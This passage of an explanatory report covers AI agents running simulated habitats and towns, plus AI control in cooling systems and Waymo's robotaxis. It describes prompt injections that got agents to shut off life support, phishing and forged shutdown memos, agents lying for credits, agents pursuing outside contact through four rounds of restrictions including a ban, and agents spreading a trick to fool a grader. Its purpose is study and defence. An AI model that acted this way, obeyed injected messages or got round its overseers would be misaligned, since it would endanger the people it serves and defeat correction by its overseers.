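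For the first six watches, the feed contained only true readings. From the seventh watch on, an attacker's message followed the readings. The attacker could try to persuade the agent that the crew's survival was not its responsibility, but could not falsify sensor readings or touch any equipment. If the agent switched off the air supply, it could see the carbon dioxide rise and switch the equipment back on at any later watch.

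Habdank ran 893 episodes with 11 models, and 720 of them passed technical checks. In 35 episodes the whole crew died while the agent kept life support off. In 12 more, one to three people died after a shutdown. None of the 38 full-length episodes without an attack had a shutdown. One crew member died in one of these 38 episodes, but the simulator gives every person a small random chance of dying even in a healthy habitat.

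The total of 35 does not measure how often such attacks would work in general, because Habdank had tried about 20 scenarios during development, mainly against Grok models, and then refined the ones that most often caused a shutdown. The total also depends on which models and conditions were chosen. The comparisons between conditions are more informative.

The agent's behavior depended heavily on how much its instructions told it to trust the feed. When the instructions described the messages as the agent's own assignment, Grok 4.6 shut down life support in all 15 episodes and never restored it. It did not shut down life support in any of the 15 episodes where the instructions described the messages as unverified text. Grok 4.7 complied in all six episodes with a trusted feed and in none of the six where the same words came from a fellow worker. Claude Sonnet 5 never complied, and the smaller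 Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in five of ten episodes.

Newer OpenAI models did much better. With a trusted feed and the same instructions and attack, GPT-5.6 models shut down life support in 16 of 17 episodes and GPT-6 models in 1 of 33. In that one episode, the GPT-6 agent restored the equipment at the next watch. Habdank gives three possible explanations. The newer models may resist such attacks in general. They may be vulnerable to different attacks, since Habdank reused the ones that had worked on GPT-5.6 without adapting them. They may also recognise a test more often and behave accordingly.

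Grok 4.7's behavior is some evidence against the last explanation. In 75% of its episodes, it referred to its surroundings as a simulation before any attack arrived. With a trusted feed, it still shut down life support, including in five episodes where it had called its surroundings a simulation. The two GPT generations cannot be compared on this point because GPT-5.6 did not reveal its reasoning.

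In 45 of the 90 episodes in which the main attack led to a shutdown, the agent restored life support at least once, but in 26 of those 45 it later switched the equipment off again. GPT-5.6 restored it more often when the carbon dioxide readings were high, which suggests that it was responding to the danger. Grok models undid a shutdown in only one of 36 episodes under this attack. In a variant where the attacker's messages later told the agent to keep life support on, Grok models restored it 17 times, always at the watch when that order arrived, so they were still following the attacker's instructions.

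Habdank also tried a harmless request to skip a redundant check of the feed. Models that gave special weight to human life should have refused the deadly request more often than the harmless one, but none clearly did. With a trusted feed, GPT-5.6 left life support off for at least one watch in 13 of 17 episodes but skipped the check in only 5 of 17. This does not prove that GPT-5.6 valued the check more than the crew, because it could compare the claim about the check with its own instructions but had no direct way to verify some of the claims in the deadly attack.

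In 70 of the 90 episodes, the agent acted before the messages had named any equipment. It had worked out the harmful step itself from a false account of its situation, so a filter that searched incoming text for dangerous commands would have found nothing to block. Habdank therefore recommends checking each action when the agent takes it, and deciding outside the model which channels may change its duties. No message the agent reads should be able to change a duty if a breach would be irreversible. In a real plant, this could mean an automatic safeguard that keeps the air supply running whatever the agent orders.

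### Steady running, rare faults and hostile input

Agents now handle routine work fairly well in simulation. The best vending agents last the year, and no habitat agent harmed its crew through a shutdown when nobody was attacking it. But the habitat was stable by default, so the air would have stayed breathable even if the agent had never touched a control. The successful grid programs also left the controls alone most of the time. A long run without failures in such a system may therefore reflect the stability of the equipment more than the skill of the agent.

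The trials also include little attack-free operation by engineering standards. In the 38 habitat episodes without an attack, agents were in charge for about 3,650 simulated hours. There were no shutdowns in that time, which shows with 95% confidence only that the rate of wrongful shutdowns is below about one in 1,200 hours. HSE's limit for claims about control systems without a safety rating is about 80 times lower.

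The trials vary in how well they test responses to rare faults. The grid contests test this best, because lines fail during operation and the program must respond within minutes. Vending-Bench 2 includes failed suppliers and late deliveries, but an agent that reacts a day late loses only a little profit. In the habitat study, the agent's own commands caused all serious deterioration, so the study shows how agents respond to persuasion but very little about how they would handle a broken pump. None of the four settings combines an equipment fault with a misleading message, although a real attacker might well wait for a fault before sending such a message.

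Hostile input did the most damage, and the usual failure rates describe it badly because an attacker, unlike a storm, can repeat a message that worked. GPT-6 had one shutdown in 33 episodes. If each new attempt had the same independent 3% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of causing at least one shutdown within 23 attempts. With so few episodes, the true rate could also be as high as 15%. A vote among several copies of an agent would not help against a message that works every time, as the trusted messages did on Grok 4.6.

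## Simulations in which AI agents govern

An agent that runs a shop or a life-support plant works under rules someone else set. Several research groups have instead let agents make the rules, or decide how to use shared resources, who belongs to the group and when to use force. The most elaborate of these simulations come from Emergence AI, a New York company that builds AI agents and ran two sets of simulated towns in 2026.

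### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the first set of simulations, in which towns of AI agents ran for 15 days. Each town had ten agents, more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. Each agent had a job, such as conflict mediator or resource strategist, and could talk, keep a diary, search the internet and read real news.

Agents had to spend credits to recharge their energy, which fell constantly, and an agent died if its energy reached zero. Each agent started with three credits. It could earn more by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who voted on who deserved a grant, and it could also steal.

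Any agent could propose a measure at the town hall, and a proposal passed if 70% of the agents supported it. A separate language model, acting as administrator, then carried out the decision, which could be to amend the constitution, create a new agent or permanently remove an existing one. Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, describes an agent called Mira that cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

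Akkil and colleagues gave five towns the same roles, rules and starting resources and varied only the model. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The table combines the paper's results with the company's totals for offences, meaning successful punches, thefts and acts of arson.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Offences | Votes | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
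| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most of any town, roughly 55% in favour | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead after about 4 days) | 183 | Few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | None | 0 |

The GPT-5-mini agents died because they did not do what they needed to do to survive. Proposals reached their town hall, but nobody voted on them. In the Grok town, one agent punched another on the first day, the victim hit back within the same minute, and five agents had committed offences by nightfall. Everyone in the Gemini town survived, although offences there were still rising on the last day.

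The Claude agents passed twelve measures on their first day, including a tax on inactive agents and a rule that public claims must be testable. Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85% as a rubber stamp, and approval in the Claude town was 98%. The voting procedure may explain part of this. The proposer counted as a supporter, and a proposal passed automatically once six others agreed, so the remaining three agents may often have had no chance to object. Proposals received an average of 5.7 votes.

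The Claude town also had the most confirmed lies. Another language model searched the logs for deception, and the researchers checked its findings against the payment records. They confirmed 18 messages in which Claude agents told others that they had no credits and would shut down, when they still had credits. They confirmed seven such messages in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. These counts overstate the number of separate lies, because a plea sent to five agents counts five times.

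Akkil and colleagues argue that the first week is enough to see where a town is heading, which would let an operator step in early. That held for violence, which differed sharply between towns within days. But the search found no suspected lies in the Claude town for the first nine days, and an inspector who approved the town at that point would have seen no offences either.

Automated monitoring also flagged truthful statements as lies. The researchers could confirm only 12 of the 28 suspected lies in the mixed town. Some of the false alarms in the audit were truthful complaints about theft and arson, so a monitor that acted on its own findings would have punished agents for reporting crimes.

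The mixed town's records were misleading too. Its agents voted to create a new resident to audit the town's economy, and the administrator marked the decision as implemented, but the new resident never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing a welcome protocol and a letter of greeting for the newcomer.

### Claude agents among other models

Emergence AI claims that safe agents can learn unsafe behaviour from their neighbours. The Claude agents committed no offences in their own town, but the two in the mixed town committed three in 8,168 actions. One of the two, Kade, committed all three, threatening a Gemini agent called Flora and then stealing from it twice.

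Akkil and colleagues call the change "normative drift", but it looks different from the gradual drift of single agents in laboratory studies. Kade committed all three offences in one episode on the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. Nobody burned anything in the Claude town, so the comparison cannot separate learning from provocation. The numbers are also small. At its mixed-town rate, Kade would have committed 1.3 offences on average over its 1,826 actions in the Claude town. If offences were independent, it would have committed none there about a quarter of the time.

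The Grok agents changed more and behaved better in the mixed town, where offences made up 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in their own town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a peaceful majority restrained them, although elsewhere they describe the same population as a high-violation majority. A simpler explanation is that the Grok agents had fewer partners in the mixed town who retaliated.

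Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91% of the offences in the paper's breakdown of the mixed town, while the third committed only three, so the model alone doesn't determine how an agent behaves. Each job in the mixed town went to just one model, which makes it hard to separate the effects of job and model.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. The breakdown by agent adds up to 237 offences, but the company reports 352, and the paper attributes 28 fires to Flora in one place and 56 in another. Akkil and colleagues suggest that offences in the mixed town levelled off because the agents ran out of reasons to offend or began to restrain each other, but the company says offences levelled off when seven of the ten agents died.

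### How far the design shaped the results

The designers gave the agents tools for punching, theft and arson to create moral dilemmas. In their instructions, they called violence criminal but also listed it as a way to raise an agent's "influence", one of the needs each agent had to keep up. According to its description, the arson tool was only for agents whose character was driven to destruction, revenge or chaos. The conflict mediator's job description recommended physical confrontation, and the intelligence specialist's included an instruction to take what it could.

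A model that is good at role-play may have treated the simulation as role-play. The 683 offences in the Gemini town are therefore weak evidence of how often the same model would steal if it managed a council's budget. The comparison between towns is more useful, because the Claude agents received the same invitations to offend and accepted none of them.

The researchers also used cheap versions of the models, because running ten agents for 15 days takes a great deal of computing. The Grok version did not reason before acting, and in laboratory studies of repeated errors, whether a model reasoned first affected the results. Akkil and colleagues say that the companies' best models might behave differently.

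The researchers ran each configuration several times but published figures for only one run, which they considered representative. They report that each town turned out broadly the same way every time, and they make no statistical claims about which model is better. The paper does not give the number of runs or the results of the others, so readers cannot judge how much the results varied between runs.

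Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells agent systems to businesses, and its account ends by calling for formally verified safeguards around AI agents. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the company has released its prompts and logs so others can check them.

A convincing replication would need an independent team that sets its measures in advance and reports every run. If a town survived in 29 runs out of 29, the team could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in ten ends in collapse. The team would also have to rotate the models through the jobs, and compare towns with and without the tools for crime. It could switch off the live news, which the platform allows, to ensure that every run faced the same events. All this would be expensive, since Emergence AI's second experiment, with eight towns, used nearly 50 billion tokens, according to Inc.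 Russia.

### Phishing, a forged memo and leaked diaries

The second experiment began on 29 June 2026 and used stronger models. Seven of the eight towns each ran on a single model: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Mistral Medium 3.5. The eighth used a mix of models. Most of the towns lasted 16 days. The Grok town died out on the fourth day, when all ten agents had been without energy for 24 hours. The same model had finished its simulated year of running a vending machine with $35.

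This time the researchers also attacked the towns. *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot*, an article in the Hungarian science magazine Qubit, describes the three attacks in detail. All three came through the messages and noticeboards that the agents used every day.

A phishing campaign began on the fourth day, offering free credits to any agent that ran ready-made code. The first message was anonymous, the second seemed to come from a resident, and the third contained the code itself, so agents no longer had to follow a link. According to Inc. Russia, agents in all seven surviving towns recognised the attack and warned the others.

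Recognising the attack did not reliably stop agents from taking part. In the Gemini town, one agent correctly identified the attack within minutes, but later copied the attacker's style to trick other agents out of money. Another used the code to raise its own bank balance. Three days later it burned down the bank because it reasoned, much as the attacker's page had suggested, that a fault in the system would then create new money. The town's credits went to the attacker's accounts, and its internal data went to an outside server.

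No town cleaned up after the attack, and some of the harm could have come back later. Three agents in the Mistral town saved the malicious code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation. An agent in the Gemini town found the link in an old message 46 hours after the campaign ended and tried to open it, but the page was already offline.

On the tenth day, the agents received a forged memo from the town hall. It warned that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI systems, including the town itself. Agents in every town reacted before anyone checked whether this was true. Those in the Gemini town amended their constitution within 78 minutes, amended it five more times after that, and voted unanimously to dissolve the bank. They also agreed to copy themselves to a nonexistent parallel world at eight in the evening.

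Agents in the DeepSeek town found out in under three hours that no such law existed, and published a correction. Over the next five days, agents still referred to the shutdown as a real threat more than 500 times, and 56 of those references came from the agent that had published the correction. In a government department, then, one agent checking the facts would not be enough unless the correction also replaced the false claim in the records that all the agents use.

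The third attack, on the thirteenth day, gave the agents a search tool that opened other agents' private diaries. The researchers told them the tool came from a hack, so the attack tested the agents' conduct rather than their ability to detect a hack. Nine agents in the Gemini town ran 185 searches, 140 of them by a single agent. An agent in the Qwen town said it would not read other agents' notes, then read them six times, looking for secrets and blackmail material.

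The GPT-5.5 agents did much better. They ran only 11 searches, all to check what had leaked about themselves. One agent offered a reward to anyone who could prove that another agent had used leaked material in a vote. This is the best example in either experiment of agents governing well under pressure, but it happened only once, in one town.

Some of the dangerous behaviour did not come from the attacks. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that agents in one scenario believed false information from other agents without checking it, and voted to "kill" a fellow agent. In the Claude town, agents studying their economy decided they needed to contact people outside the simulation. Inc. Russia reports that they set up public channels and received replies from four real people. The agents kept pursuing this goal through four rounds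 of restrictions from the researchers, including an explicit ban in their instructions. When the researchers finally blocked outside contact, the agents took a collective vow of silence and sent each other about 81% fewer messages.

The researchers were watching and could change the instructions at any time, but they needed several attempts to stop one plan. They also had trouble understanding the agents' messages. According to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, the share that observers could not understand reached about 55% in the Gemini town, 50% in the GPT town and over 40% in the Claude town. It almost always stayed below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral towns.

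Much of this language was shorthand, the kind any workplace develops. The GPT-5.5 agents, for example, used "clean null" for a search that had demonstrably found nothing. Obscure language is therefore a poor sign of misconduct, and the GPT-5.5 agents handled the leaked diaries well while being among the hardest to understand. But an auditor who arrived after two weeks would have struggled to understand the minutes.

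Emergence AI concludes that the software around the agents should prevent them from running outside code, paying unknown accounts or saving a stranger's text in their notes, so that a town's defences don't depend on an agent's judgment. Qubit points out that the company sells services built on this principle, but the recommendation is sensible, and Habdank made a similar one after the attacks on the simulated lunar habitat. Such barriers would have prevented the theft from the bank, but the agents in the Gemini town could still have rewritten their constitution over a hoax, because they were allowed to amend it.

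### Shared resources and teams

So much happens in these towns that it is hard to say why one fails. Simpler simulations isolate a single problem, such as a shared resource that everyone is tempted to overuse. The usual starting point is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose how much to catch, and then the remaining fish double, up to that limit. Each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 15, the lake holds only 50 tons the next month, and a second catch of that size empties it.

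Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested depleted the shared resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did considerably better when they could talk to one another, and when they were prompted to consider what would happen if everybody took as much as they themselves planned to take. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the survival rates are out of date, but the prompt is easy to test on newer models.

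Agents that share a goal can also copy one another's misconduct. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 mathematical problems. After about an hour they had solved 37 correctly. One agent then found a way to fool the program that graded the answers, and the trick spread through the group's shared library of knowledge. Within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get credit for the other 34 problems. Some were reluctant at first but used the trick under competitive pressure.

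The shared library had become a source of common-cause failure. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise warns that a group of individually safe agents is often unsafe.

### Nuclear war games

Crises test a government differently, because leaders must make grave decisions quickly without knowing their opponent's intentions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early study by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model controlled eight imaginary nations for 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, though nuclear strikes were rare. These models are now mainly of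 historical interest.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London repeated the exercise with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 crises in which each side led a nuclear power. On every turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. These actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

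In 95% of Payne's games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Full-scale strategic attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave way to its opponent, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look safer than it was.

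The rates of escalation depend heavily on the rules of the game. Listing nuclear strikes alongside diplomatic notes encourages players to consider the strikes, and a model may treat the game as fiction. Only models played, so the results do not show whether people would have been more cautious under the same rules. Payne does not expect any government to give an AI system control of its nuclear weapons. The findings matter more for models that advise officials during a crisis, where never recommending concessions could do harm well before anyone considered a nuclear strike.

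### Scoring a government

Success is much harder to define for a simulated town than for a war game, which has an outcome that nearly everyone wants to avoid. Akkil and colleagues scored their towns on eleven measures, including survival, offences, votes, inequality and the number of new constitutional articles, and the ranking changes with the measure. The Gemini town, with 683 offences, did as well on survival as the Claude town, which had none. The GPT-5-mini town had the second-fewest offences, although everyone in it was dead within a week.

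Measures of political activity have the same weakness. Akkil and colleagues treat a town as healthy when between 55% and 85% of votes are in favour, because that range leaves room for both agreement and dissent. But a town could stay within it while passing foolish laws, and a sensible proposal may deserve unanimous support. The Claude agents added 32 articles to their constitution, which shows that they were active but, as the researchers acknowledge, not whether anyone obeyed the articles. The agents in the Gemini town responded to the forged memo quickly and unanimously, but their whole response was pointless.

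The planned attacks offer a partial way around this problem. Few people would dispute that a government should find out whether a threatened shutdown is real before responding, even if they disagree about the right response, so researchers can score that step without settling any political question. They could also check whether agents treat identical cases alike, whether decisions marked as implemented have taken effect, and whether agents hear from an accused agent before voting to remove it. Such tests would catch many kinds of bad government, but an administration could pass all of them and still spend public money on things that hardly anyone wants.

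Legitimacy is harder still to simulate. The agents in these towns governed themselves, and each had a vote. A benefits office run by agents would make decisions about people who may never have agreed to the arrangement. The legitimacy of those decisions would depend partly on whether the people affected could appeal, obtain reasons and vote out whoever had put the agents in charge. Researchers could build a simulated town whose human residents have these powers, and observe whether the agents respect those powers when the residents want something the agents consider a mistake.

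## The operating record of AI and automation in infrastructure

Some machine-learning systems now control real equipment with little human attention. The most detailed accounts cover driverless taxis and the cooling of large buildings. Both kinds of system repeatedly make the same few decisions, so their performance is easier to measure than that of an agent running a town.

### Google's data-centre cooling

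In 2016 Google began using a neural network from its AI laboratory DeepMind to recommend settings for its data centres' cooling equipment. Staff decided whether to apply each recommendation, and the system cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But the staff found that applying the recommendations took too much effort, as Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. The staff asked whether the system could make the changes itself, and in 2018 Google announced that the system was doing so in several data centres.

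Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system rejects any combination that would break the operators' limits or whose effects it cannot predict with confidence. From the rest, it chooses the one it predicts will use the least energy. The data centre's local control system checks these settings against its own list of limits before applying them, so a bad prediction cannot by itself push the plant outside the local limits. If the AI does break a limit, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also return to ordinary rule-based control at any time.

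Gamble and Gao stress that expert operators still supervised Google's cooling algorithm, although MIT Technology Review described it as managing the cooling all by itself. Cooling was at first 12% more efficient than before AI control, and about 30% more efficient after nine months. Google had confined the system to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the system fell back to rule-based control or how often staff overrode it, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from their account.

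### Live trials in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later project in much more detail. The project tested reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Commercial buildings are harder to cool than Google's data centres because demand changes with the number of people inside and the controller has to coordinate several chillers, the machines that cool the water.

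The controller used 50 readings to choose 12 settings every five minutes. It first generated about 100,000 permitted combinations. For each one, a group of neural networks predicted the energy use and the conditions that would follow, such as a water temperature. The networks had learned from the same data but started from different random values, so their disagreement gave a measure of uncertainty. If their average prediction for some condition was μ, the spread of their predictions was σ and the upper limit was u, the controller kept a combination only if

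μ + ασ ≤ u

where α sets how cautious the controller is. From the remaining combinations, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding a penalty for uncertainty. Occasionally it favoured an uncertain one in order to learn from the result. The networks retrained every day on all the data so far.

The learned controller had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the resulting conditions. It could guarantee the limits on settings, because a program can check a setting before applying it. Meeting the limits on conditions depended on predictions, and Luo and colleagues accepted occasional small violations. The learned controller kept within these limits about as often as the rule-based controller it was tested against. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and others contradicted each other, leaving no permitted action. Facility managers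 could easily recognise a bad situation, but had never had to write down every limit precisely.

Each trial lasted three months, with the two controllers taking alternate days. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, although engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand. It saved least in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment was running near its maximum and the controller had few choices.

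Alternating the controllers made the comparison fair, but it limited the learned controller to runs of about a day. Engineers were also fixing its software and adjusting its limits during the trials. The trials are therefore good evidence of energy savings but weak evidence of how the controller would perform unattended for a year. Readings from the temperature sensors drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated them, and chillers lose efficiency over months as dirt and mineral scale build up. Daily retraining helps the controller adjust to such changes, but it depends on the same sensors. Luo and colleagues also did not let the controller choose the order in which the chillers take turns, because the effects of that choice last for weeks.

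A cooling controller can make some errors over a year and still do its job, because most of its poor choices only waste a little energy until the next reading, and the limits on its settings stop the worst ones.

It is unclear how widely such systems run today. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the work of Luo and colleagues as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because the controller may use another method of prediction and control. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that the technique has reduced energy and water use in Meta's data centres in a range of weather. Google says on its data-centre website that its sites used 9 units of energy on cooling and other overheads for every 100 used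 on computing in 2025. This is very efficient, but it does not show what sets the controls. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could achieve.

### Electricity and water

Power grids have relied on rule-based automation for decades. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and other programs adjust the output of power stations every few seconds. Both act far too fast for a person to approve each action. Grid operators describe a more modest role for machine learning. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, presents it as a way to improve forecasts and give real-time recommendations to control-room staff, who then make the decision.

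PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, has also experimented with AI. Its conference paper on the results lists five needs that a grid company must meet before it can deploy AI successfully and keep it working (PJM, 2024). The American Public Power Association reports that NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, has since published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. The white paper notes the large number of new products and the growing complexity of the grid.

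ERCOT's paper dates from 2025 and PJM's from 2024, so either company may have gone further with AI since then. But their caution makes sense, because a wrong switching order can immediately black out a district.

It is less clear which decisions water utilities allow AI to make. Pumping should suit a learned controller fairly well, because a full storage tank gives staff hours to correct a mistake. Chemical dosing suits one less well, because people may drink badly treated water before a laboratory test reveals the error.

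### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis provide by far the largest public record of a learned system acting among people who never agreed to deal with it. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety website, Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

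| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

By these figures, Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, they have driven for about 18 million hours, with one such crash about every six million hours. That rate would fall within SIL 2, a level in the industrial standard for safety functions in continuous use. The comparison is rough, because other drivers may have caused some of the crashes, and with so few crashes the true rate could be nearly three times as high. Still, no other machine-learning system operating in public has this kind of evidence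 for its safety.

Waymo adjusts the human crash rates that it compares with its own. People report only about two-thirds of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate. It also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its own cars drive most. The method comes from peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. Waymo concedes that no perfect comparison exists. Its human figures leave out freeways, do not allow for the time of day, and include drunk and tired drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated.

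The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, compared crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars with those of human drivers for 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies had reported even trivial scrapes, so researchers read the reports and counted only crashes they judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common, almost the same as in Waymo's own analysis.

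In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The gap between the two San Francisco figures shows how much the result depends on which crashes a researcher counts, since IIHS also included crashes that damaged only property. Both analyses rely on the companies' crash reports and on mileage that Waymo chooses to publish. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

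Crashes can increase even as the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, even though its accident rate per million miles was falling.

### Remote staff

Waymo's cars drive without continuous human monitoring, but they can request help from remote staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They answer questions about what the car has encountered, and the software may reject their advice. This counts as unsupervised operation, but the crash record reflects the combined performance of the cars and the remote staff.

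It is unknown how much of the record depends on remote workers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he asked refused to say how often these workers step in. The frequency matters because a car that requests help once a month is much closer to working alone than one that requests it on every trip.

Human help can also cause the error. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped behind a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports, citing federal investigators' preliminary findings, that the worker wrongly answered no. The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

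### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

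This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that at about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual number. The staff fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer blocked junctions. Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later.

Suppose 800 cars each request help every ten minutes during a power cut, and each request takes one minute to answer. Answering them all would keep 80 people busy, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide two months after the outage. With fewer people, the queue would keep growing for as long as the lights were out. On a normal day the cars need help at different times, so a small team can serve a large fleet. A power cut is a common-cause failure: it makes all the cars need help at once, which creates more requests than the human backup can handle.

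Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops happened because cars were stuck in traffic, not because they were at dark traffic lights. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to be the number of stops.

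The same authority reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes.

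Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the software in the cars. Waymo's account supports that view. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. According to a comment published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis were also blocking others, which is hard to clear if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

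Stopping and requesting help is usually the safest choice for one car that can't determine how to proceed, but when hundreds of cars do it on the same evening, they obstruct ambulances. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell all its cars that an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. These changes should help in the next power cut, though perhaps not in an earthquake that also damaged the mobile network.

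### Faults that came back after a fix

Waymo can correct a mistake in every car at once by updating the software, which no taxi company can do with its drivers, but these corrections don't always work. In December 2025 the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they sometimes drove past school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, asked in November 2026 whether the update had solved the problem, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo said every car had the fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

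Freeway roadworks are the other case. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its cars might enter a construction zone at speed because they failed to recognise it or put too much weight on avoiding another hazard. The company paused freeway trips in May and made corrections, but in November three of its cars entered an active construction site on the same freeway south of San Francisco. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. It was still working on a remedy when it issued another recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

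The freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they do not appear in the crash statistics. A fleet can have a low crash rate over millions of ordinary miles and still repeat a fault in a rare situation, and every car with the same software shares that fault. In these cases, regulators, police officers and schools noticed the problem and reported it, but far fewer people can observe an agent working inside a company's computer systems.

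### The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

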